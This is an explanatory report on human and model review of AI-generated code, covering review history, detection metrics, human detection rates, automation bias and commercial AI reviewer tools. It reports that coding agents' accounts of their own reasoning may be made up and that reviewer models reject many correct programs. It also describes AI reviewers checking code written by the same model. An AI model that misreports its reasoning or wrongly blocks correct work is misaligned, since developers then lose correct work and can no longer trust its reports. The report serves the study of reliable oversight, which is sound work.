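# Reviewing AI-generated code: reading by people and review by other models

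## What code review is for and how its results are measured

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it enters the shared code. Companies and open-source projects adopted the practice when only people wrote and reviewed code. Language models now write much of the code that teams merge, and they can also review it.

### From prompt to merge

Suppose a web shop charges 5 euros for every delivery, and its owners decide that orders of 50 euros or more should ship free. A developer gives that rule as a prompt to a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. The agent finds the function that computes the delivery charge and adds a condition that sets the charge to zero if the order total is greater than 50. It also writes two tests, which are short programs that call the function and compare its result with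 the expected one. One test uses an order of 40 euros and the other an order of 60, and both pass. In this report, "writer model" means the model that produced the code.

The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that others can check first, and briefly describes what changed and why. The hosting service shows the proposal as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. It also starts automatic checks that build the program, run all the old and new tests, and perhaps check the formatting. All the checks pass.

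Next, a reviewer reads the diff. This may be a colleague, a second model (the reviewer model), or both in turn. A reviewer who compares the new condition with the owners' rule will notice that customers still pay for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, because the code makes delivery free only above 50 euros and the rule was 50 or more. Neither test covers that amount. The reviewer leaves a comment on the line, and the developer passes it to the agent, which corrects the comparison and adds a test at 50 euros. The checks run again, the reviewer approves, and the developer merges the change into the shared code, which goes out to customers in the next release. If the reviewer had approved the first version, the mistake would have become an escaped defect, which is a defect that passes review and gets merged.

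The reviewer here did a static review, which means reading the code without running it or its tests. The reviewer found a problem that the tests could not catch, because the model that wrote the code had also chosen the test cases and left out the one that would have revealed it.

### From formal inspection to light review

Code review has a formal predecessor at IBM, which Fagan described in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. The procedure had fixed roles and steps. About four people took part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. After an overview, each of them studied the material alone. Then the group went through the logic together, taking every branch at least once. The purpose of the meeting was to find errors, and Fagan ruled out looking for solutions during it. The coder fixed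 the errors afterwards and the moderator checked the fixes. If the rework changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Code inspection was slow. Fagan gave a rate of about 150 lines an hour for systems code and advised sessions of no more than two hours, because most teams detected fewer errors after that. The whole process took 90 to 100 hours of people's time. He justified this time on the grounds that repairing an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than repairing it in the last half of development. He also insisted that managers never use inspection results to appraise programmers.

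In the programmer Kent Beck's account, *Party of One for Code Review!*, hardly anyone followed the procedure. Teams kept its central idea, that other people can see problems the author cannot, and dropped the formal steps. Open-source projects then added a second reason for review, because maintainers often did not know who had sent in a change and could not trust that person to leave the system working.

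Bacchelli and Bird studied the lighter form of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They define it as review that is informal, uses a software tool and happens regularly. In Microsoft's tool, CodeFlow, an author bundled the changed files, chose the reviewers and wrote a description. The reviewers received an email, read the diff when they had time, attached comments to particular lines and signed off. A pull request works in much the same way.

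Bacchelli and Bird also asked 873 programmers why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the first reason for 44 percent of them. For 39 percent it was keeping standards, which the survey called code improvement and which covers readable code, consistent naming, adherence to the team's conventions and the removal of dead code. Only 8 percent put spreading knowledge first, although all but one of the developers interviewed brought it up. They said that the author learns from the comments and the reviewer learns a part of the program. Shared ownership, the first reason for 6 percent, means that more than one person understands each part of the code and nobody treats a part as theirs alone. Some managers added that review prevents anyone from changing the code in secret.

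### What review delivered when people wrote the code

The results did not match the ranking. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from across Microsoft's products into nine categories by subject. Code improvements made up 29 percent of the comments, and defects came fourth at 14 percent. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic, mostly simple slips such as a forgotten corner case, and 5 were about security. These reviewers typically caught mistakes like the one in the delivery charge and seldom raised design problems.

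*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reported nearly the same proportions. About 15 percent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. It also found that developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that the median wait from request to final sign-off was about 24 hours.

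Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortage of defect comments to the difficulty of understanding changes. Reviewers told them that working out the reason for a change was the hardest part of the job, and surveyed programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review, whereas commenting on layout requires little. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code. Czerwonka and colleagues also found that familiarity with the code mattered. Code authors judged only 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67 percent by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments became less useful as changes grew, noticeably so from 20 files upwards.

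Both studies describe people reading code that people wrote, at one company, before language models could program. They provide a baseline, but their findings apply to model-written code only where the causes behind them still hold. Reviewers surely still need to understand a change, but they may no longer walk to the author's desk to ask about it, as reviewers at Microsoft did in 20 to 40 percent of cases.

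### How much code models now write

Google's chief executive wrote in April that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (Pichai, *Cloud Next '26*, 2026). The share was 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025.

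Both companies sell the models in question and produced their own figures, which may not measure the same thing. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and notes that its attribution has gaps. Its leaders have given 90 percent or more for a wider count that includes scripts and experiments. Pichai does not explain how Google counts. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an outside study, published in the journal *Science*, that found a much lower share. It estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in the United States, and less elsewhere. The study covers public code by all kinds of programmers at an earlier date, so it does not refute the companies' figures, but it is a reason not to apply them to the whole industry.

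For review, volume matters more than share. Anthropic states that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. If reading time grew in step with lines, the six hours a week that Czerwonka and colleagues measured would become 48. The exact number is unreliable because it combines figures from different companies and decades, but no plausible correction would bring it back to six. Anthropic now calls human code review "a new bottleneck".

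Beck thinks review was already failing before models began writing code. Pull requests sat for days, reviewers skimmed them, and he admits he approved changes he hadn't had time to understand. Now that a model can produce code faster than anyone can read it, he thinks it is still necessary to check that a change does what the developer asked for, and to watch whether the program's structure is decaying to the point where neither people nor models can safely alter it. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, sponsored Beck's newsletter that quarter, and the post discusses its product, though neither need depends on that product.

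Review also spreads less knowledge when a model writes the code. A colleague who receives the same comment twice usually learns from it, and the reviewer can stop looking for that error. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, points out that a model does not learn from a reviewer's comment in any lasting way, so he advises turning each recurring error into an automatic test. He also denies that review is for catching bugs at all, whether models or people wrote the code, because human attention is too unreliable. That overstates the case, since reviewers at Microsoft did catch defects. The dispute is about how many they missed, which cannot be determined by counting comments.

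### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a pull request larger than the one for the delivery charge contains 10 defects. A reviewer returns 8 findings. Four identify real defects, and the other four are objections to correct code.

Recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds, here 4 of 10, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of the findings that are real defects, here 4 of 8, or 50 percent. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

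F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44

That is about 44 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. If 10 defects occupy 10 lines of a 1,000-line change, a reviewer that flags every line has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 1 percent. Their ordinary average is just over 50 percent, but F1 is about 2 percent.

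F1 weights precision and recall equally, which few teams would do. In code that moves money, one missed defect can do more harm than a hundred false findings. But false findings also do harm beyond the time they take. Glyph describes the alert fatigue that sets in when most warnings are wrong and people stop weighing them properly. A team comparing reviewers should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

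A review also ends in a decision. Suppose the author repairs the four real defects the review found, and the reviewer then approves the pull request. Six defects remain, so this is a false acceptance, which means approving code that is wrong. If the reviewer blocks the change because of the four mistaken findings, or rewrites the lines they refer to, this is overcorrection, which means rejecting or rewriting code that was right. If such a rewrite breaks a program that worked, it has caused a regression.

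The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes that a reviewer approves, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right changes that it rejects or rewrites. Both are calculated over many changes and count each change once, so they can differ from recall, which counts defects. A reviewer that finds one of ten defects in a change and blocks the change has a recall of 10 percent but has not falsely accepted anything.

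Recall is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because its denominator includes the defects that nobody found. The example gives that total as 10. Fagan, who called the same ratio "error detection efficiency", estimated it by counting the errors that turned up after inspection. For a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found 8 more, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use added any. He divided 38 by 46 and reported 82 percent. The 46 leaves out any error that nobody ran into, so the true figure is the same or lower. A team that trusts such a rate can also use it to estimate how many errors remain. If inspections find half of all errors and today's inspection found 10, then about 10 are still in the program.

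The 15 percent from Microsoft is the share of review comments that identify defects. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that this does not measure the rate of detection. If 15 of 100 comments identify defects, recall is perfect if the code held 15 defects, but only 10 percent if it held 150. The figure does not measure precision either, since a fair comment about a variable's name is not a false alarm.

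### The choices a team faces

Automated tools can do some of this work without a reviewer. Glyph assigns logical errors to automated tests, layout to formatting programs, common mistakes to linters (programs that scan code for known bad patterns) and common security problems to security scanners. These tools apply the same rules to every change, however many there are, but they check only what somebody has specified, as the two tests for the delivery charge did.

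A team that wants a model to review its code must also choose which one. The model that wrote the code can review it in the same conversation or in a new one, or the team can use a model from another developer. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Claude wrote most of that code, so the arrangement depends on how well a model judges work like its own.

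A team can require a person to approve every pull request, as Google's engineers still do according to Pichai, or only some. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for dropping the requirement on routine changes. When a person does review a change, the Microsoft data suggest that review works better if the reviewer already knows that part of the code and the change covers fewer than 20 files. Writer models can easily exceed that limit, since a single prompt can produce a diff of any size.

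## How people read AI-generated code, and what they catch

Reading a diff from top to bottom shows a reviewer what the new code does. Judging whether it does the right thing requires comparing it with something outside the code, so a careful reviewer starts there.

### A reading procedure

1. Establish the intended behaviour. Read the request, which for model-written code includes the prompt, and note what the program must do, what it already did and must keep doing, and what should happen at the limits of each rule.
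2. Read the tests and the interfaces. An interface is the part of a function that other code relies on: its name, its inputs and what it returns. The tests show which cases the author thought of.
3. Trace the risky paths. Follow the values through any code that moves money, checks permissions, deletes data or handles input from outside.
4. Take the change in small pieces, each of which makes sense alone.
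5. Run the code on inputs that would reveal a mistake, beginning with cases the tests leave out.

Research supports some of these steps separately, but this does not prove that the whole sequence works. For instance, reading the tests first has a modest benefit. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who began with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the program itself. Finding more defects in the tests matters more when the same model wrote the program and its tests, as it did for the delivery charge.

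Suppose the web shop lets its staff refund part of an order, and the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid. The existing function enforces this rule:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("invalid refund")
    pay_back(order, amount)
    order.refunded += amount
```

A developer asks the agent for clearer error messages, and the agent returns this:

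```python
def refund(order, amount):
    """Refund all or part of an order."""
    check_refund_amount(amount, order.paid)
    pay_back(order, amount)
    order.refunded += amount

def check_refund_amount(amount, limit):
    """Reject a refund outside the permitted range."""
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("A refund must be greater than zero.")
    if amount > limit:
        raise ValueError(f"A refund cannot exceed {limit} euros.")
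```

The new version is easier to read than the old one, with descriptive names, a line of explanation for each function and a separate message for each error, but it compares the refund with the whole payment instead of what is left of it. A customer who paid 80 euros and got 50 back can now get another 50. The agent also adds three tests, which check that a refund of 30 euros succeeds and that refunds of 90 and 0 fail. All three pass, but they miss the bug because each uses a new order of 80 euros with nothing refunded yet.

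A reviewer who has noted the rule knows that it applies to the sum of several refunds, and can see that the tests look incomplete because none of them refunds the same order twice. By tracing the payment, the reviewer finds that the function passes `order.paid` as the limit. It still adds each refund to `order.refunded` but no longer checks that total. The removed lines in the diff show where the subtraction used to be. The reviewer can then run two refunds of 50 euros on an order of 80, see that both succeed, and attach that case to the comment as a new test. The change is too short to need splitting.

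### How fast and how much people can read

The best-known reading rate, Fagan's 150 lines an hour, is half a century old and was for a team working through systems code together. At that rate, a pull request of 1,000 lines takes almost seven hours, or four of his two-hour sessions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers up to ten minutes for Python files of about 77 lines, which is roughly 460 lines an hour for someone who used all the time. The study set that limit for short, self-contained files and did not test whether people read well at that speed. Neither figure shows how fast someone can read model-written code before missing more defects.

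The evidence on the size of a change is more recent and consistently favours small changes. It includes Microsoft's 20-file threshold and an experiment, covered in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, in which reviewers did worse on larger and more complex changes. In the same experiment, people with more working memory were better at finding delocalised defects, which readers can see only by combining code from several places. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that changes across many files often demand more than working memory can hold.

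Security defects show a similar pattern. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when the change touched more directories or when they had done more reviews in the past, and more likely when the review took longer. The researchers advise distributing reviews among developers to avoid fatigue. They selected the reviews by outcome, so their data show which circumstances are associated with missed defects, but not how often reviewers miss them.

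### How many planted defects reviewers find

Researchers measure detection rates by planting defects in code and counting how many reviewers find them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 developers reviewed a code change online that contained a corner-case bug and a security flaw. For 80 of them, the flaw was an SQL injection, where the program builds a database command from a user's text, which lets the user insert their own commands. The other 66 had a flaw with the same root cause, a failure to check input, but without the familiar database command.

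Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a similar experiment with 150 developers, using code that had two security flaws. The code leaked sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, and others learned beforehand that the researchers were interested in security.

| Planted defect | Instruction | Found by | Source |
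|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | None | 76 of 146 (52%) | *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* |
| SQL injection | None | 52 of 80 (65%) | *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* |
| Less familiar input flaw | None | 14 of 66 (21%) | *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* |
| Leak in error message | None | 1 of 33 (3%) | Braz and colleagues |
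| Leak in error message | Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | Braz and colleagues |
| MD5 for passwords | None | 7 of 33 (21%) | Braz and colleagues |
| MD5 for passwords | Look for security issues | 25 of 41 (61%) | Braz and colleagues |

Almost half the developers missed an ordinary corner-case bug like the one in the first version of the delivery charge. They missed security flaws more often, unless the flaws were well known or they were looking for them. Only one developer who hadn't been told to look for security flaws noticed that an error message leaked information, and that developer worked at a bank that warns its staff about such leaks. Another, who missed it, said they had been reading for structure and readability.

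Many reviewers evidently missed flaws they had the knowledge to find. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told reviewers who had missed a security flaw that the code contained one. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the less familiar flaw found it after the warning, so a reminder helps less when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

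Braz and colleagues gave some participants a general security checklist and others a short one tailored to the planted flaws. Neither group did significantly better than participants who were only told that security mattered. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) also found no significant difference between readers without a checklist, who found about 43 percent of the defects, and readers with one, who found about 35 percent.

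Telling reviewers to focus on one kind of problem may make them more likely to miss others. Among the developers who looked again after the security warning, none who had missed the corner-case bug the first time found it the second time. The experiment by Braz and colleagues could not test for this effect because it included only security flaws. A team could ask one reviewer to look for security problems and another to check that the code behaves as intended.

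These percentages may be lower than they would be in ordinary work. The participants were online volunteers who had no stake in the code and were not familiar with it. At Microsoft, familiarity with the code made reviewers' comments more useful.

### What changes when a model wrote the code

Reviewers usually know something about the colleague whose code they are reading. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) mentions how senior the person is, which parts of the program they know well and which parts they tend to rush. The reviewer can also ask about anything that looks odd. Model-written code comes with no such history, and nothing in its style distinguishes a routine line from one the model was unlikely to get right.

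The person who wrote the prompt can say what they wanted, but may not know why the model solved the problem as it did. Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) caution in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that a model's account of its own reasoning may be made up. Practitioners in their study complained that agents sound certain of a solution and then abandon it as soon as a user objects.

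The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that the fluency of AI-generated code makes its faults harder to see. People err through slips, overload or misunderstanding, and another person who thinks differently can often spot the mistake. Models produce likely continuations of text, so their code looks plausible even when it is wrong. He adds that programmers who don't understand a system can't get far in changing it by hand, but reviewers can approve a model's change while wrongly believing they understand it.

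He bases this argument on psychology and offers no measurements of code review. There is some evidence that tidy code can be unsafe. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human-written programs with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, yet it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Those models are now old, so the defect rates may no longer hold, but reviewers still have no reason to treat simplicity as a sign of safety.

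These problems get worse as changes get larger, because a reviewer who can't tell which lines are suspect has to read every line. Changes written by models tend to be larger and to touch more files than changes written by people.

### A design for reading changes across many files

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, from Lund University and the toolmaker JetBrains, asked practitioners what would help them review AI-generated changes. At a workshop, 17 people who had reviewed such changes wrote down 64 difficulties. They sorted these into groups and voted on which were easy, annoying or dangerous. The group about trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous", and lack of control received the other five. The researchers concluded that the central problem is trust calibration, by which they mean matching the effort spent on each part of a change to its risk.

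That conclusion partly reflects which problems the researchers chose to consider. Broken code and misunderstood intent came up more often than lack of trust, but the researchers set both aside as problems to solve when the model generates the code, even though reviewers still have to deal with them.

Seven of the practitioners returned to design a better way of reading code, with three levels. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, perhaps a diagram of the parts it affects, and then assesses one file at a time, guided by risk ratings. One proposal was to rate a line as riskier if people had seldom changed it before. Finally, the reviewer reads the code in chunks, each the smallest set of edits, possibly across several files, that a developer can apply without breaking the build or the tests.

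The researchers tested the idea with an animated demonstration and a survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because these appeared to come from language models. About a third of the remaining 43 respondents had taken part in the workshops. The 43 rated the chunk level highest, at 3.9 out of 5, and 63 percent expected the tool to require less effort than their current one. Nobody reviewed code with it, so the study shows that practitioners like the design, but not whether it helps them find defects. The studies of change size give some independent support for the use of chunks.

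### Reading code that carries an AI label

Khojah and colleagues examined whether people read code differently when they believe a model wrote it. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years of experience, each review four Python files presented as pull requests. All the code came from open-source versions that predated ChatGPT, so people had written it. The researchers planted faults and poor style in the files and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They labelled each passage for some participants but not for others, so that they could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

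An eye tracker recorded fixations (pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot) and saccades (the jumps between them). Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added 5 seconds, or about 33 percent, for one six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average. It added 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a more complex 25-line passage, and made no meaningful difference on very short ones. The jumps stayed the same length. The researchers regard short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they concluded that participants had spent more time without being more thorough.

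The conclusion depends on that measure, but someone can move through the lines in equally small steps while thinking harder about each one. The paper also cites earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The researchers did not score whether anyone found the planted faults, so the experiment cannot settle the question or provide a detection rate for code with an AI label.

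In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted models. Those with more trust expected the logic to be sound and checked readability and consistency, while those with less trust concentrated on the logic. One game developer said that strange complexity in a colleague's code suggests a reason behind it, but in a model's code it just looks strange. Such expectations can lead a reviewer to check the wrong things, since someone who checks the new refund function for readability and consistency will find little to object to.

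Fourteen participants also used the prompt. Five used it to check the code against the requirements, seven used it to understand the code, and two did both. The researchers recommend keeping prompts available to reviewers, which seems sensible, but a prompt rarely covers everything the code must do. In the refund example, the prompt was a request for clearer error messages, and the rule that the change broke was in the old code.

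### Wrong code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured what people catch. Its 36 participants, mostly programmers with intermediate Python skills, each completed six tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function to a specification. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement or failed on an edge case but passed the checks, as the refund function did. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

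Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent) and accepted the wrong code in the other 43 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

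Time on the task distinguished caught defects from missed ones much better than confidence did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures do not show how much longer reading would have improved detection. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other also tended to report checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. A manager judging whether a change is safe will probably learn more by asking how the reviewer checked it than by asking how sure the reviewer is.

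Feedback seems to help. Participants' success with silent defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may account for part of the gain. A visible failure had a much shorter effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but alertness seems to fade as soon as the agent gets something right.

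The difference between the 39 percent and the 52 percent for the corner-case bug in the 2021 experiment can't be attributed to models, because the people, programs and defects all differed. Within this study, success varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks. Participants had also requested the code themselves, and a second person might have read it with more detachment.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed generated assertions, statements that must be true at some point in a program, such as that a total is never negative. They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. This weakens the second step of the reading procedure. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, a reviewer who reads the tests first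 may accept a wrong one and then judge the code by it.

The other experiment predates code-writing language models and concerned older program repair tools, which generate fixes for known bugs by other methods. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 35 professional developers assessed 189 such fixes, with five independent judgments of each. All five agreed on 118 fixes (62 percent). The researchers also generated tests to find differences in behaviour, which showed that several fixes previously labelled correct were wrong. Running the code can therefore catch mistakes that people miss even after several readings.

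### Automation bias

People may stop checking for themselves once an automated tool has given its verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag.

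Suppose a reviewer model examines the new refund function and recommends changing `amount > limit` to `amount >= limit`. Accepting this would be an error of commission and cause a regression, because the shop could no longer refund an order in full. If the developer rejects the advice but approves the function because the model reported no other problems, they make an error of omission, and the missing check on the total gets through. Passing tests can mislead the developer in the same way.

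Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in aviation and system monitoring that found errors of both omission and commission, and *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of clinical decision support in which incorrect advice led clinicians into errors of commission. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people annotating data with AI assistance corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting bad code probably takes extra effort too, since a reviewer can approve a change with a click but may need an hour to prove a defect.

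The evidence from code is thinner. *Looks Fine to Me* fits the pattern, because people readily noticed defects that made the checks fail and missed most of those that didn't. But every participant had the checks, so the experiment cannot show how many more defects they would have found without them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closer to a test, because its 29 practitioners carried out 72 reviews, some with an automatically generated review and some without. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews redirected people's attention and led them to find a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and people did not save time or become more confident. The reviewers clearly followed the tool's lead, but that summary gives no sign that they found fewer serious defects than they would have alone, which is what errors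 of omission would require.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, research on AI-assisted decisions has found that an AI tool's explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the experiment on assertions, poor explanations made programmers less accurate and more confident. A comment that comes with a failing test is safer, because the reviewer can run the test instead of judging the argument.

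Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, which has reduced over-reliance in other kinds of AI-assisted decisions. In code review, people would read the change and write down any concerns before opening the reviewer model's comments. This takes little effort to try, and a team can plant a few defects to see whether its reviewers catch more of them this way.

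## How a model reviews code, and the errors it makes

In the simplest setup, a model gets a diff and a request to list the problems. The products that companies now run on their pull requests gather information about the change, propose possible defects, check each one, and post those that pass as comments.

### From diff to comment

The problems a reviewing model can find depend first on how much of the code it is given. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer they trained for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They write that most earlier tools gave the model only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it. This is the fastest way to review, but the model can't tell how the change interacts with the rest of the program.

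The diff for the new refund function in the previous section shows that the subtraction is gone. Whether this matters depends on `pay_back`, which might itself refuse to pay out more than the customer can still be refunded. A model with access to the repository (all the project's files) can read `pay_back` to find out. If it also has the owners' rule and the tests, it can make the same comparisons as a human reviewer, and if it can run code, it can try two refunds on one order.

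Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's product of that name, describes the later steps. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different type of problem. A verification step then checks these candidate findings against what the code does and removes false alarms. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches each to the relevant line. It labels a finding "important" if the author should fix it before merging, "nit" if it is minor, and "pre-existing" if the bug was in the codebase before the change. The author can expand a comment to read why the system flagged the line and how it verified the problem.

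The product never blocks a merge by itself, but a team can write automation that does so when the review reports an important finding. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block the merge either, and it doesn't restart. A team therefore has to confirm that the review finished before taking a lack of comments to mean that it found no problems.

By default, the product looks for bugs that would break the program in use and ignores formatting and missing tests. In the delivery charge example, it should report the wrong comparison but not the missing test at 50 euros. Teams can change this with a file called `REVIEW.md`, which is added to every agent's instructions. They can use it to redefine what counts as important, exclude generated code, limit the number of nits, or require that any claim about behaviour cite a file and line. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the most important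 rules.

### How many findings to report

Every review tool needs a confidence threshold for reporting an issue. According to a talk about the OpenAI work, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, telling GPT-5 to report every possible issue gives high recall but reduces precision. Telling it to report only serious bugs that the author would certainly fix has the opposite effect.

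Trębacz and colleagues write the choice as the expected value of showing a finding to a developer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a certain bug after release would take 60 minutes, that checking the review comment takes 10, and that a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of harm by distracting people and making them trust the tool less. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, the comment's value in minutes is 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. In a personal research notebook, where the same bug might take only 20 minutes to fix, p has to exceed about 71 percent. In the refund function, where it might take 10 hours, about 4 percent is enough. A single threshold for all of a company's code will therefore be wrong for much of it.

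Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI chose precision for their code reviewer and accepted modestly lower recall, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They favored recall over precision for the automatic checks that score a model's code during training, since no one has to read the false alarms there.

Anthropic's verification step uses more computing to check which candidates are real, so that the tool can discard false ones without discarding as many true ones. This is expensive. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs 15 to 25 dollars. A company with 100 pull requests a day would pay 1,500 to 2,500 dollars a day to review each one once, and more if it repeated the review after every update. InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers doubted whether this was practical for teams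 that merge a lot of code.

### The developers' own figures

Anthropic runs the product on nearly all its own pull requests. Since it began doing so, the share that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16 percent to 54 percent. The product finds issues in 84 percent of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes under 50 lines. Engineers mark less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. Anthropic reports that the product once caught a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

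The 1 percent figure counts findings that nobody rated the same as findings that an engineer confirmed, so it doesn't establish a precision of 99 percent. The post reports neither the share of findings that engineers rated nor the recall. The rise from 16 to 54 percent doesn't measure recall, and neither did Microsoft's comment counts.

OpenAI counts how often authors change their code after a comment from its reviewer, which happened for 52.7 percent of comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on people's pull requests. Changing code takes more effort than leaving a finding unmarked, so this is a stricter test than Anthropic's, though authors may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. The two companies' figures can't show which reviewer is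 better.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computing the reviewer could use on a change. They measured its recall on issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had raised and people had confirmed, so their recall, like Fagan's, leaves out defects that nobody had found. With a small fraction of the computing the writer model had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious issues, and more computing mostly reduced false alarms. But recall fell faster on Codex's code than on people's code as the reviewer's computing was cut. A team that wants to save money should therefore be more reluctant to cut it for model-written changes.

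### Rejecting correct code

The formula for deciding whether to show a finding requires a good estimate of how likely the finding is to be correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, show how far off a model can be. They gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement, without letting the models run it. The study used more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public collections of programming problems. Each task had a correct program and a defective one, so the researchers could measure both overcorrection and false acceptance.

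They used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second asked for the verdict and then a short explanation. The third asked for the verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results for HumanEval, with the share of correct programs that the model rejected followed by the share of defective programs that it accepted:

| Reviewer model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
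|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
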